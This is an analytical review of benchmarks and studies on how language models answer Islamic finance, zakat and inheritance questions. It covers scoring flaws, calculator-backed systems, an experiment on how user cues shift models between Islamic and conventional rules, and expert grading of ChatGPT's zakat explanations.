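The 5% tolerance can also hide a more serious mistake. Suppose a bank buys a car for 20,000 dollars and resells it at a 10% mark-up, payable in 12 monthly instalments. The customer owes 22,000 dollars. A model that treated the deal as an ordinary loan at 10% a year, with interest only on the unpaid balance, would get a total of about 21,100. The program would mark this answer as correct because it is only 4.1% too low, even though the model had used the interest formula that murabaha is meant to replace. Xie and colleagues chose 5% because auditors generally regard smaller deviations as immaterial. That threshold is reasonable for company accounts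 but too loose for a fixed debt or a religious duty.

### Why small mathematics models came first

The researchers gave the questions to eight models without worked examples. Two small models trained for mathematics, MetaMath-7B and WizardMath-7B, scored highest, with 62.4% and 61.2%. They did substantially better than much larger frontier models and models trained for finance. The abstract names only these two, so it is unclear whether the "frontier" models were GPT-5 or something older.

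The order is surprising because *FinChain* reports the reverse. MetaMath got 24.0% of final answers right there, the lowest score in the main results, and WizardMath got 41.3%, while GPT-5 got 82.0% and GPT-4.1 got 84.7%. So the small models are not better at financial arithmetic in general.

They are also unlikely to know more about Islamic law. A small model trained on mathematics problems should do badly on questions that require it to recall the rules. If the questions state the rules, the model only has to do arithmetic, which the large models do better.

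The way the program reads answers could explain both rankings. A model trained on school mathematics usually ends with a single number, which is easy for a program to find. A larger model may end with a paragraph of advice about the nisab and a suggestion to consult a scholar. *FinChain* probably has a similar problem. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length before it answers, scored 29.0%, while its sister model DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 84.2%. The test limited each answer to 4,096 tokens (pieces of words), so DeepSeek-R1 may often have run out of room. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that their scoring is sensitive to how a model lays out its answer.

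The large models also do better on tests of inheritance law. *Assessing Large Language Models on Islamic Legal Reasoning* (Bouchekif, Rashwani and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models on 1,000 multiple-choice questions, some of which required working out each heir's share. It reports that OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 got more than 90% right, while ALLaM, Fanar, Llama and Mistral got less than half. Layout matters much less here because each answer is a single letter.

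### Scores below chance

Some of the zakat benchmark's questions require a yes or no answer, such as whether a person's wealth reaches the nisab. The eight models averaged 23.4% on these questions, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing.

Ignorance alone cannot explain this, because a model that knew nothing and guessed would also get about half right. There are two better explanations.

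One possible explanation for the 23.4% score is a systematic error. A model that always answered "yes" would get this score if "yes" was correct for only 23.4% of the questions. A model could also misread a rule the same way each time, or the answer key could be wrong.

The other is that the program could not read many of the answers. If it expected "True" and a model wrote "Yes, zakat is due because the savings exceed the nisab", an exact match would fail. Suppose the models were right 90% of the time but the program could read only 26% of their answers. The score would be:

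0.90 × 0.26 = 0.234

The calculation half of Togmanov's thesis, ShariaBench, helps somewhat in choosing between them. It also has expert-checked templates in six categories and six languages. Mathematics models again come first, and yes-or-no questions are again the main failure. It is probably an extension of the same project, so the agreement is not independent confirmation. But Togmanov adds that models of every family and size failed on the yes-or-no questions. Larger models usually know more, as the fatwa results showed, so they should have done better if the problem were a lack of knowledge. A failure that all the models share points to a problem in the test, such as the answer key or the program that reads the answers.

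Togmanov interprets the results differently, as a sharp gap between knowing a rule and applying it. That gap may exist, but these scores are weak evidence for it. Reading a hundred of the failed answers would probably settle the matter. Another test is to reverse each question, so that "Is zakat due?" becomes "Is this person exempt?" The score would then rise a lot if the model always says "yes", but not if its answers are unreadable. Without such a check, the 23.4% is not proof that models misapply the rules of zakat three times out of four.

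### Leaving the arithmetic to a calculator

Developers can avoid much of the problem by having an ordinary program do the calculations instead of the language model. *Fanar-Sadiq*, from the Qatar Computing Research Institute, works this way for zakat and inheritance. A language model first classifies the user's question. For a zakat calculation, the model extracts the assets, amounts and debts and passes them to a program with fixed rules. The system then explains the result with citations.

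The zakat program adds up cash, gold, silver, trade goods, shares and money owed to the user, subtracts debts, compares the total with the nisab, and applies the usual rate. It has separate rules for crops and livestock, and it handles foreign currencies and major cryptocurrencies. It always sets the nisab at the lower of the gold and silver values, so that more people pay and the poor benefit. Under this rule, Amina in the example above would owe 150 dollars on her 6,000.

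The program applies the same zakat rules whatever the user's school of law. Someone whose school exempts gold jewellery that a woman wears would have to know this and leave the jewellery out. The published procedure also does not check whether the user has held the money for a lunar year. It only warns the user about the holding period, so someone who received the money last month could still be shown an amount to pay.

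The inheritance program deals with schools of law more fully. The Qur'an assigns fixed fractions to certain relatives, and these can add up to more than the whole estate. Suppose a woman leaves 130,000 dollars to her husband, her mother and two daughters. The husband's share is 1/4, the mother's 1/6 and the daughters' 2/3 together:

3/12 + 2/12 + 8/12 = 13/12

The program reduces all the shares in proportion, a step called awl, and divides the estate into thirteenths. The husband gets 30,000, the mother 20,000 and each daughter 40,000.

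Sometimes the heirs' shares add up to less than the whole estate, and jurists disagree about who gets the rest. If a woman leaves 120,000 dollars and her only heirs are her husband (1/4) and one daughter (1/2), 30,000 is left over. If a spouse has no claim to the remainder, the daughter gets 90,000 in total and the husband 30,000. If the husband shares in it, the daughter gets 80,000 and he gets 40,000. In disputed cases like this, the program shows the results of the different schools side by side.

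### How accurate the calculators are

*Fanar-Sadiq* gives no accuracy figure for its zakat calculator. It does report a test of the inheritance calculator on fatwas from the website IslamWeb, in which GPT-5 judged whether the calculated shares matched those in the fatwas. They matched in 802 of 883 cases (90.8%), matched in part in 20 and did not match in 35. The other 26 were unclear.

In a second run, which used a different method to extract the facts and judge the results, only 84.5% matched. A fixed program gives the same output for the same input, so the six-point difference must come from the extraction and judging. Some of the apparent errors probably did not come from the calculator. But users also depend on the extraction, because the right formula gives the wrong shares if the model misses an heir, such as a grandmother.

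The language model also has to recognise that a question calls for the calculator. In a test on 705 real queries, the system chose the right category 90.1% of the time, slightly more often than GPT-5 without special training (89.3%). Only about 37 of those queries were zakat calculations, too few to show how reliably the system recognises them. If the system misclassifies a calculation question, the language model answers it directly, with the errors that the calculator was supposed to prevent.

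On 1,000 multiple-choice questions about inheritance, the full system, which includes the language model Fanar and a calculator, scored 72.2%. Without the calculator, Fanar scored 63.5% and GPT-5 scored 93.0%. The developers say the system may compute the shares correctly and then pick the wrong option, which is plausible. Still, GPT-5 did better without the calculator than Fanar did with it, so the obvious next step is to give GPT-5 the calculator.

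*MAWARITH* (2026), another inheritance test, takes the correct shares from an online calculator, to which two experts then added the reasoning. *MAWARITH* notes that such a calculator works only after someone has put the case into a fixed format. The hard part for a language model is turning a story about a family into that format.

A third design uses the calculator to prepare examples. *CVPD at QIAS 2026* (2026) describes the system that won a competition on inheritance cases in Arabic, with a score of 0.935 that counted the intermediate steps as well as the final shares. A rule-based calculator generated a large collection of solved cases. The system looks up relevant cases for the language model and requires it to answer in a strict format, and a final check rejects answers whose parts are inconsistent. A strict format would also remove most of the doubt about the yes-or-no questions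 on zakat.

### What the calculator cannot decide

What counts as wealth in a zakat calculation often depends on a fact or a ruling that the user has not supplied. For example, a flat worth 300,000 dollars that was bought for resale is a trade good, and the owner owes 7,500 dollars in zakat a year. Most jurists hold that no zakat is due on the flat itself if the owner rents it to tenants. The price doesn't show which case applies, so the model has to get that information from the user.

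Debts are just as difficult. Suppose someone has 40,000 dollars in savings and owes 200,000 on a house, with 12,000 of that due in the next year. No zakat is due if the whole debt is deducted, but 700 dollars is due on the remaining 28,000 if only the next year's payments are. *Fanar-Sadiq* deducts "eligible debts", but which debts are eligible is a question for jurists, as is how to value company shares.

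Some religious authorities also distinguish between calculating zakat and ruling on it. Sada El-Balad's *ما حكم استخدام تطبيقات الذكاء الاصطناعي في حساب الزكاة؟* reports a fatwa from Egypt's Dar al-Ifta that allows people to use AI for the arithmetic of zakat, but not as an independent source of the rulings. They must first learn the rulings from specialists, enter correct information and check the result. In Al Bayan's *أحمد الحداد لـ"البيان": لا يجوز الاعتماد على "تشات جي بي تي*, Ahmad al-Haddad, a senior mufti in Dubai, also rejects ChatGPT as a source of fatwas on zakat and warns that asking it does not discharge a person's obligation.

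Even a fixed calculator depends on legal judgment as well as arithmetic. *Fanar-Sadiq* adopts the lower nisab, though jurists disagree about which nisab to use. Amina, who has 6,000 dollars, owes 150 dollars under the lower nisab and nothing under the higher one.

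## An experiment that varies what the user reveals

In the tests described so far, researchers told the model to answer by Islamic rules or asked about a subject, such as zakat, that has no conventional equivalent. But people who ask a chatbot how to pay for a car in instalments often don't say which rules to use. The model then has to choose between Islamic and conventional rules, which is known as framework selection, and it may base that choice on something the user mentions in passing, such as a name, a city or a fast. In *Right Frame, Wrong Rule*, released in September 2026, Elbadry and colleagues varied what the user reveals and recorded which framework each model chose and whether it got that framework's rule right.

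### Four answers to each question

The questions come from SAHM's set on AAOIFI standards. Two experts in Islamic finance chose the ones that a customer might ask and that the two frameworks answer differently. They dropped questions where both frameworks lead to the same economic outcome, leaving 304. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rewrote each question to remove words that hint at a framework, such as "murabaha" or "profit-sharing", and translated it into English. The experts reviewed both versions.

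Each question has four answers, a right and a wrong one for both Islamic and conventional finance. Suppose a customer buying equipment from a bank in instalments misses a payment they could afford, and asks what the bank may charge. In this simplified example, the right answers follow the paper's summary of the rules on defaulting debtors, and the wrong ones are only illustrations.

| | Right | Wrong |
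|---|---|---|
| Islamic | The bank may not charge interest on the late sum. It may collect a penalty as a deterrent, but must give it to charity. | The bank may keep the penalty to make up for the profit it lost while waiting. |
| Conventional | The bank may charge default interest, within the limits of the law on debt collection. | The bank may charge default interest on the whole price from the day of the purchase. |

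Claude Sonnet 4.5 also wrote the wrong answers. Its instructions were to keep the tone, length and numbers of the cited standards, and to insert two or three errors that only an expert would notice. One of the wrong Islamic answers requires a 30% deposit and makes the customer liable for damage before taking possession of the goods. Neither rule is in the standard the answer cites, and the second would remove the risk that makes a murabaha a sale.

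The experiment counts AAOIFI's answer as the right Islamic one, but other authorities treat late payment differently. The rule that late-payment penalties must go to charity began as a practical compromise, according to Islamic Finance News' *Permissibility of financial compensation in istisnah*. Customers who owed money to both Islamic and conventional banks paid the conventional bank first, because their debt to the Islamic bank did not grow. Sharia boards in the Gulf then allowed Islamic banks to charge a penalty if they gave it away. The International Islamic Fiqh Academy's *Penalty Clause* forbids penalty clauses against buyers who are late with instalments, whether they cannot pay or will not. A contract clause in the Saudi central bank's rulebook, SAMA's *Payment of Late Payment Amount* (2021), lets the unpaid party recover its actual costs first and give only the rest to charity.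 AAOIFI's own rule, in *Procrastinating Debtor*, covers only debtors who are able to pay. A model could therefore lose credit for an answer that a recognised authority supports.

The researchers put one of 50 short texts before each question. Most are cues about the user, such as "I am a Muslim" or "I live in Riyadh", and the rest include a neutral sentence and a version with no text. They removed implausible pairs, such as a hedge-fund employee asking on the fund's behalf about a personal credit card, which left about 39 versions of each question. Across twelve models and two languages, this gives roughly 280,000 answers. Two control sets of 64 and 41 questions cover matters on which only one of the frameworks has rules of its own.

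### Counting the choice and the error separately

The first measure is the share of all answers that are Islamic, whether right or wrong:

Islamic share = (right Islamic + wrong Islamic) / all answers

The second is the share of those Islamic answers that are wrong:

Islamic error rate = wrong Islamic / (right Islamic + wrong Islamic)

Google's open model Gemma-3-27B shows why both are necessary. Without a cue, 3.9% of its answers in English were Islamic, which is 12 out of 304, and four of the 12 were wrong. After the sentence "I want a Shariah-compliant option", 96.4% were Islamic, or 293 answers. Of these, 57% were wrong:

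293 × 0.57 = 167 wrong, and 293 − 167 = 126 right

Gemma used the framework the user wanted 96% of the time, but only 126 of its 304 answers (41%) gave a correct Islamic rule. A test that recorded only the framework would miss this difference.

Elbadry and colleagues use the term "stereotype trap" for this pattern, in which a cue moves the model to a framework whose rules it often gets wrong. How much harm that does depends on what the user wants. Someone who wants an Islamic product is better off after the cue, because the number of correct Islamic answers rises from 8 to 126, though false Islamic answers also become a serious danger. Someone who mentions their religion but wants an ordinary loan may no longer get the correct answer they would have received without the cue. On the 48 questions about shares, sukuk and other securities, Gemma chose a correct answer from either framework 43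 times without a cue and 19 times after the request for a sharia-compliant option.

The rise in Gemma's error rate, from 33% to 57%, is weaker evidence that the cue itself makes the model less accurate, because the first figure is based on only 12 answers. The two rates may also cover different kinds of questions. Gemma rarely chooses an Islamic answer without the cue, and may do so mainly when it can identify the rule, but the cue makes it choose one for almost every question, including those where it cannot.

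### Defaults and error rates

The table gives the English results for all twelve models, before and after the request for a sharia-compliant option. The last column is the share of Islamic answers multiplied by the share of those answers that are right.

| Model | Islamic answers, no cue (%) | Islamic answers, after request (%) | Wrong among these (%) | Right Islamic answers, after request (% of all) |
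|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 84 | 99 | 8 | 92 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 41 | 99 | 6 | 93 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 28 | 98 | 11 | 87 |
| SILMA 9B | 18 | 90 | 70 | 27 |
| ALLaM 7B | 16 | 74 | 57 | 32 |
| Fanar 9B | 13 | 77 | 60 | 30 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 13 | 70 | 79 | 15 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 9 | 91 | 69 | 29 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 8 | 97 | 66 | 33 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8 | 84 | 69 | 26 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 4 | 96 | 57 | 41 |
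| Llama-3.1-8B | 3 | 63 | 75 | 15 |

Without a cue, the models differ widely in which framework they use. Claude Opus 4.5 gave an Islamic answer three times as often as Claude Sonnet 4.5, from the same company, and the nine smaller models almost always gave a conventional one. All twelve models gave Islamic answers more often in Arabic, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's share of Islamic answers rose from 28% to 82%. Language is a poor guide to what a particular person wants, because many Arabic speakers are not Muslim and many Muslims use conventional banks.

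These defaults may not carry over to ordinary conversation. The four answer options in the experiment include two Islamic ones with AAOIFI standard numbers, which may lead the model to treat the question as one about Islamic finance. A chatbot user supplies no such list, so Claude Opus 4.5 might answer the same question by conventional rules if it had to write the answer itself.

The three frontier models got 6% to 11% of their Islamic answers wrong, and the other nine got 57% to 79% wrong. Guessing between the two Islamic options would give a 50% error rate, so the wrong options evidently attracted these nine models, which was the aim of Claude Sonnet 4.5's instructions. Gemma's 57% error rate therefore measures how easily a plausible false rule misleads it, not how often it would make up such a rule unprompted.

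Training in Arabic may have helped a little. ALLaM got 57% of its Islamic answers wrong and Fanar 60%, compared with 69% to 75% for general models of similar size, but SILMA was within that range at 70%. All three had done much better on SAHM's multiple-choice fatwa questions, where the wrong options were common misconceptions rather than close imitations of the right answer.

### Names, habits, jobs and cities

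The next table shows how far some of the cues changed the Islamic share in English, averaged over the twelve models.

| What the user reveals | Change (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Wants a sharia-compliant option | +66 |
| Works at an Islamic bank | +62 |
| "I am a Muslim." | +49 |
| Has just paid zakat | +30 |
| Mentions Ramadan, iftar or the hajj | +27 |
| Lives in Riyadh | +24 |
| Lives in Tehran | +22 |
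| Lives in Cairo | +16 |
| Lives in Karachi | +15 |
| Has a man's name such as Abdulrahman | +13 |
| Lives in Kuala Lumpur | +9 |
| Has a Christian Arab man's name such as Boutros | +5 |
| "I am a Christian." | +5 |
| Has a religiously neutral Arab man's name such as Rayan | +4 |
| Lives in London | −3 |
| Works at a conventional bank | −5 |
| "I follow no religion." | −11 |

The averages understate the effect on some models. Claude Opus 4.5, for example, started at 84%, so no cue could raise it by more than 16 points. A neutral sentence with no information moved a model by 2.4 points on average, so the small effect of the London cue may be noise.

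Mentioning a religious habit had more than half the effect of stating one's faith outright. A user who writes "After paying my Zakat" has not asked for Islamic finance but may well want to avoid riba, so the inference is reasonable. Names are a much weaker basis for such a guess, and they had less effect. The figures from Elbadry and colleagues don't support their claim that the models treat Christian Arab names like Muslim ones while ignoring neutral Arab names. For men, Christian Arab names had an effect of 5 points and neutral names 4, and Christian Arab women's names had almost no effect.

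The occupation cues worked only when they contained the word "Islamic". A job at an Islamic bank had nearly the same effect as a direct request, while a job as a commodity trader or at a pension fund changed the share by less than three points. The researchers had predicted that traders would get more Islamic answers, because some Islamic contracts were designed for trade in crops and other goods, but they report that the prediction failed.

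The effect of a user's city on the answers didn't match local banking. Iran permits only Islamic banks, while Saudi Arabia also licenses conventional ones, yet Riyadh and Tehran had about the same effect. Islamic banks have a third of the market in Malaysia and 5% in Egypt by the figures the paper cites, but Cairo had a larger effect than Kuala Lumpur. City could also outweigh what users said about themselves. A user who professed no religion but lived in the Gulf got 13 points more Islamic answers than a user who revealed nothing. That is a mistake where both kinds of bank operate, because the customer can choose between them.

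The sentence "I am a Christian" lowered the Islamic share of the frontier models by 14 points on average, as one would expect, but raised that of Gemma-3-27B and Qwen2.5-14B by 22 points. The two open models seem to have responded to the mention of religion rather than to the specific religion.

Cues in the prompt also change what models write in open-ended tasks. Khan, Umer and colleagues (2026), in *When Personalization Becomes Bias*, asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok for short emails from a financial adviser to a client about shares, a house or life insurance. They varied the religion of both people and collected 432 emails, starting in May 2025. When the prompt named no religion, the emails never contained religious language. When it gave both people the same religion, 24 of 27 sets of instructions produced explicit religious framing. The models used words such as "halal"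 and "Sharia-compliant" more often and more fluently than comparable Hindu terms.

The models also made assumptions about clients whose religion the prompt did not state. In 21 of 27 cases with a religious adviser and such a client, the email appealed to the adviser's faith. But asking for an email from "a Muslim financial advisor" makes religion look relevant, so some of this is just the models following the prompt. Khan and colleagues studied wording and did not check whether the advice was correct. Their results support the finding that cues matter in free text, but cannot show whether the error rates in *Right Frame, Wrong Rule* would be similar in free text.

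### Questions with only one set of rules

A cue might confuse a model that would otherwise know the rule. To test this, Elbadry and colleagues used questions with no conventional counterpart, on zakat, waqf (a religious endowment), musaqah (a contract to tend someone's trees for a share of the fruit) and ju'ala (a reward for completing a task). Even with an explicit request for a sharia-compliant answer, the frontier models got about 6% of their Islamic answers wrong, and the other groups of models got 52% to 58% wrong.

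The other control set covers questions on which Islamic finance has no distinct rule. The frontier models chose the correct conventional answer 97% of the time, and the other groups averaged 80% to 85%. The smaller models are therefore reasonably good at finance in general, but they have learned conventional rules much better than Islamic ones, or can at least reject false conventional rules more reliably than false Islamic ones.

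The second possibility deserves attention because the wrong conventional answers seem to have been easier to spot. The researchers checked whether strong models avoided each wrong option more often than weak models did, as they should if the option is well made. The check was passed by 95% of the wrong conventional options and 73% of the wrong Islamic ones. Some of the remaining 27% may be defensible answers, or errors too subtle for any model to notice, and either would raise the Islamic error rates.

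The researchers also report that the cues made models switch from a correct conventional answer to a wrong Islamic one 1,084 times, and from a correct Islamic answer to a wrong conventional one 122 times. Part of that gap arises because a model that gives Islamic answers 4% of the time by default has very few correct ones to switch from.

### Who wrote the options, and in what order they appeared

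Claude Sonnet 4.5 rewrote the questions, drafted the conventional answers, wrote the wrong answers and then took the test. It might have recognised the wrong answers it had written, which would have lowered its error rate. If so, the advantage was small, because it made more errors than the other two frontier models. Gemini 3 Flash made the fewest errors, and a familiar style may have helped it, because another Gemini model had drafted the SAHM answers used as the correct Islamic options. The researchers checked that Claude Sonnet 4.5's role in removing implausible pairs had not distorted the ranking of the cues, but that check does not cover the options it wrote.

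The order of the options is a more serious problem. Four options can appear in 24 orders, and each question appeared in only one. In English, Gemini 3 Flash chose the right Islamic answer 62% of the time when it was option A, but only 43% of the time when it was option D. For Claude Opus 4.5, the figures were 83% and 68%. Some of the gap may come from differences in difficulty, since the questions with the right answer at A were not the same as those with it at D.

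That cannot explain Llama-3.1-8B's results in Arabic. It chose the right Islamic answer 53% of the time when it was option B and at most 0.5% of the time when it was any other option, so its scores mostly reflect a preference for the letter B. A model that chooses by letter will pick right and wrong Islamic answers about equally often, which pushes its error rate towards 50%. This problem does not undermine the frontier models' low error rates, but the small models' high rates partly reflect how they handle multiple choice.

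### Do models suppress the right answer?

A model that picks a false rule may not know the true one, or it may know something about it but not use it in the answer. The first problem calls for better training data, while a better prompt might be enough to fix the second. To tell them apart, Elbadry and colleagues examined the internals of eight open models, using questions where a model gave the correct conventional answer without a cue but an incorrect Islamic answer with one.

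A language model passes text through a stack of layers, typically 30 to 60, each of which updates a long list of numbers for every word or piece of a word. The numbers for the last position, after the final layer, determine the answer. The researchers' first method, activation patching, changes those numbers partway through:

1. Run the question without the cue, and save the numbers at the last position after each layer.
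2. Run it again with the cue, but replace the numbers after one chosen layer with the saved ones.
3. See whether the model returns to its original conventional answer.
4. Repeat for every layer.

Replacing early layers had no effect. Replacing layers beyond a certain point restored the conventional answer in 59% to 100% of cases. That point was between 55% and 84% of the way through the layers, depending on the model, and it hardly moved when the researchers changed the cue. They call it a gate, where the model's answer becomes fixed.

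Such a point must exist, because replacing the numbers after the last layer replaces everything that determines the output. Only its position is informative, and that position is probably not specific to Islamic finance. In *The Hard Decision Layer*, Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026) found a similar jump in four models on common-sense and science questions. In Llama-3.1-8B, the jump usually came at layer 18 of 32, 56% of the way through, and Elbadry and colleagues put the gate in the same model at 55%. They seem to have found the point where Llama settles on an option in any multiple-choice test.

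The claim about suppression is based on a second method, the logit lens, which converts the numbers after an intermediate layer into probabilities for the next word. The model normally does this only after its last layer. The researchers subtracted the probability of the wrong Islamic option from that of the right one. In six of the eight models, the difference was positive at some earlier layer and turned negative at the gate. In ALLaM, it fell from +0.59 to −0.31. They conclude that these six models "held the correct answer early" and then suppressed it, while the two Gemma-3 models never had it.

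The evidence for this is thin. The analysis includes only questions that the model ended up getting wrong, so the difference was bound to be negative at the end. The researchers also classified each model by its highest value across layers, and a value that fluctuates at random will usually be above zero in at least one layer. In the experiments of Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal, early readings matched the right option about 25% of the time, the rate for random guessing. Early readings are sometimes informative, though, with exceptions such as 43% for Llama when the options had numbers instead of letters.

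A bias toward one answer letter could produce a large difference without any knowledge. ALLaM had only ten questions of the required kind for the direct request. If its early layers gave option A a probability near 1 every time, and A happened to be the right Islamic answer in six of those questions and the wrong one in none, the difference would be about +0.6.

The lens can also miss a model's knowledge. In Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026), *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, two small models identified the right option soon after reading the list, but connected it to its letter only in later layers. The early information was at the end of the list of options, not at the last position, where Elbadry and colleagues took their readings. *PatchLens* (2026), a paper on explaining such tools to non-experts, warns that the lens shows what information is present at a layer, not what the model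 uses or will say.

Activation patching does change the model's behaviour, and Elbadry and colleagues say they rest their causal claims on it alone. But it restored the correct conventional answer, not the correct Islamic one that the models had supposedly suppressed. An older study, *Overthinking the Truth* (2023), shows what a direct test could look like. The researchers gave models examples with false answers and found that accuracy was higher at intermediate layers than at the end. They then disabled the late layers' attention heads, which bring in information from earlier in the text, and recovered almost all of the lost accuracy. If the same operation made ALLaM choose the correct Islamic rule in every order of the options, the case for suppression would be much stronger.

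Elbadry and colleagues also found that models with a later gate made fewer errors. The correlation was −0.78 across only eight models, so the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.2 to −0.96. The two models trained for Arabic are also among those with the latest gates.

They recommend more training data on Islamic finance, which fits ignorance better than suppression. They point to the Arabic questions on gold and collateral, the only group on which asking for a sharia-compliant option lowered the error rates of all three Arabic models, by about 16 points. The rules on trading gold are among the most thoroughly codified in AAOIFI's standards, so the models may have learned them in training. But the group has only 20 questions, so 16 points is a difference of about three answers.

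## Expert grading of written answers

Chatbots answer questions about zakat with several paragraphs of explanation, and a multiple-choice score does not show whether those paragraphs are right. A few researchers, most of them in Indonesia, have asked chatbots to explain Islamic finance or zakat and compared the answers with books or scholars' views. Most tested models from 2023 and 2024 that companies have since replaced, so the scores are out of date. The mistakes are still worth studying because a multiple-choice test would have missed many of them.

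### ChatGPT on zakat

In May 2024, Athief, Hakim and colleagues asked GPT-3.5, then the free version of ChatGPT, to explain twelve aspects of zakat (*Artificial Intelligence and Islamic Law*, 2026). They used neutral prompts and sometimes added a follow-up question. They compared the answers with three sources: al-Qaradawi's *Fiqh al Zakah*, Ahmad Sarwat's encyclopedia of Islamic law, and the guidelines of the Indonesian agency BAZNAS. A valid answer had to agree with at least one source and be consistent with the basic principles of the others.

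Experts gave each answer two grades from 0 to 5, one for validity (accuracy) and one for adequacy (whether it covered what a reader needs). The design follows *ChatGPT's Validity and Reliability in Islamic Legal Studies* (Susanti, Tanjung and colleagues, 2025), which tested ChatGPT on waqf (religious endowments). In that paper's scoring guide, a validity grade of 5 means the answer agrees with the references in everything but wording, a 3 means only about half of it agrees, and a 1 means it is fundamentally inaccurate.

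| Subject | Validity | Adequacy |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | 5 | 0.5 |
| Conditions | 4.5 | 4 |
| Nisab | 3.5 | 5 |
| One-year holding period | 4.5 | 5 |
| Kinds of wealth that count | 3.5 | 5 |
| Recipients | 0.5 | 3 |
| **Basic concepts, average** | **3.58** | **3.75** |
| Gold, silver and money | 4 | 3.5 |
| Trade goods | 5 | 2.5 |
| Crops | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Buried treasure and minerals | 1.5 | 5 |
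| Livestock | 2 | 4.5 |
| **Classical assets, average** | **3** | **3.6** |
| **Modern zakat** | **1** | **0.5** |

(The paper gives the average adequacy for classical assets as 3.5, but the five grades average 3.6.)

The averages depend heavily on a few answers. Without the answer on recipients, average validity on basic concepts would be 4.2 instead of 3.58. The validity score for modern zakat is a single grade covering several answers, so the drop from 3.58 to 1 is weak evidence that ChatGPT's answers were much less valid on modern assets than on old ones.

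Grading adequacy separately from correctness shows when an answer is accurate but incomplete. Everything ChatGPT wrote about trade goods was correct, but it did not explain whether a shopkeeper should count the stock, the profit or the money that customers owe. A reader could follow the advice and still pay the wrong amount. A multiple-choice test cannot detect such omissions because the options already contain the details.

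### Gold, herds and recipients

ChatGPT gave the example of a person with 100 grams of gold. It correctly put the nisab at 85 grams but charged zakat only on the 15 grams above it, which comes to 0.375 grams instead of 2.5. No Sunni school supports this method. Abu Hanifa's minority view is almost the reverse, since it exempts the extra 15 grams.

The mistake probably comes from an ambiguous sentence earlier in the same answer, which says that zakat is obligatory only on wealth that exceeds the nisab. That is true only if "wealth" means the whole holding rather than the part above the nisab. A multiple-choice question about the threshold or the rate would not have revealed the confusion, because ChatGPT had both numbers right.

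The rule always undercharges by the zakat on 85 grams, or 2.125 grams of gold. This shortfall is proportionally larger for small holdings. Someone with 100 grams would pay 85% too little, while someone with 1,000 grams would pay 8.5% too little (22.875 grams instead of 25). Athief and colleagues called the error significant but still gave the answer 3.5 for validity because the rest of it was sound. A whole answer can therefore get a respectable grade even when its one sentence on how much to pay is wrong.

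The answer on livestock had a similar fault. ChatGPT gave the correct minimum herd size for each animal, but it calculated the zakat due by dividing the number of animals by that minimum, whereas the actual scale rises in steps.

| Herd | ChatGPT's calculation | Amount due |
|---|---|---|
| 50 goats | 50 ÷ 40 = 1.25 goats | 1 goat |
| 20 cattle | 20 ÷ 30 = 0.67, rounded up to 1 | Nothing, because the minimum is 30 |
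| 8 camels | 8 ÷ 5 = 1.6, rounded up to 2 camels | 1 goat or sheep |

A herder who followed the last calculation would hand over a quarter of the camels instead of one goat.

The answer on recipients got the lowest validity grade, 0.5. The Qur'an names eight categories, and ChatGPT listed seven:

1. the poor and the needy, merged into one category
2. debtors
3. slaves seeking freedom, which it labelled *fi sabilillah*, the Arabic for "in the cause of God"
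4. new converts
5. preachers and missionary work
6. the people who collect and administer zakat
7. public welfare, including infrastructure, schools and health care

ChatGPT's list omits stranded travellers. Some jurists interpret "the cause of God" broadly enough to include preaching and public works, but ChatGPT listed these two as separate categories and attached the phrase to the freeing of slaves. A charity that relied on the list might spend zakat on a road, which many jurists would not accept.

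### Where the graders went wrong

Human experts make mistakes too, and readers can check some of the grades against the answers quoted in full in the paper. ChatGPT wrote that a farmer must own a crop for a full year before zakat is due, although farmers pay at harvest. Athief and colleagues list several other faults in that answer but do not mention this one. They also gave full marks for validity to a definition of zakat that included missionary work and general public interests among its uses, but marked down the answer on recipients for including the same two items.

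The graders also doubted a largely correct statement. ChatGPT gave 87.48 grams of gold and 612.36 grams of silver as alternative nisab figures. The graders could not find these numbers in their references and suspected an error. Both numbers are standard in South Asia, where Muslims set the nisab at 7.5 tolas of gold or 52.5 tolas of silver, and a tola is about 11.664 grams. ChatGPT's only mistake was to attribute the difference to the schools of law, when it comes mainly from different conversions of old weights.

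The graders also wanted the answer on gold to say that women's jewellery is exempt, although the Hanafi school requires zakat on it. Atif and colleagues avoided this problem in their test of rulings by keeping a separate answer for each Sunni school.

Athief and colleagues do not report how many people graded the answers or how often the graders agreed. They also do not report asking any question more than once, though a chatbot can answer the same question differently each time. Research on medical chatbots is often stricter on these points. For *Artificial Intelligence Chatbots as Sources of Implant Dentistry Information for the Public*, researchers asked three chatbots 20 questions on three occasions, and two specialists graded the answers.

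Susanti and colleagues submitted each of their 14 prompts only once, reasoning that real users want a quick answer. This is a fair test of a typical first reply, but it can't show whether the next user would get the same one. The zakat answers suggest that this matters, because ChatGPT was inconsistent even between types of wealth. It applied zakat only to the amount of gold above the nisab, but correctly applied it to the total value of trade goods.

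### Living expenses and zakat on salaries

ChatGPT's low grade for modern zakat is partly due to vague answers. When the researchers asked how people practise zakat in the modern era, it wrote about online payment and banking. They also marked its answer on salaries wrong, but that grade is open to dispute.

ChatGPT's method was to add up a lunar year's income, subtract "primary and secondary" living expenses, and pay 2.5% of the rest as zakat. Athief and colleagues called this inaccurate because they read Indonesian fatwas and BAZNAS rules as applying zakat to gross income. But they acknowledge that none of their three main references explains in detail how to treat living expenses. They took the gross-income standard from other publications, so the answer did not fail the test they had set.

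Jurists disagree on whether zakat is due on salaries. According to a zakat guide from Crescents of Brisbane, a Muslim community group in Australia, scholars traditionally did not require zakat on salaries, because zakat on a person's cash at the end of the year already covers whatever they have saved. Some modern jurists do require it on earned income, and several of them first allow a deduction for usual personal expenses.

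The question has also been debated in Indonesia. The country's main council of Muslim scholars, Majelis Ulama Indonesia (MUI), issued a fatwa, *Zakat Penghasilan* (2003), because people kept asking about zakat on the salaries of employees and the fees of doctors and lawyers. Fifteen years later, a gathering of scholars was still considering whether zakat falls on gross or net pay. Its document, MUI's *Ijtima' Ulama Tahun 2018 tentang Obyek Zakat Penghasilan* (2018), lists as one of the general conditions for zakat that the wealth must exceed a person's basic needs.

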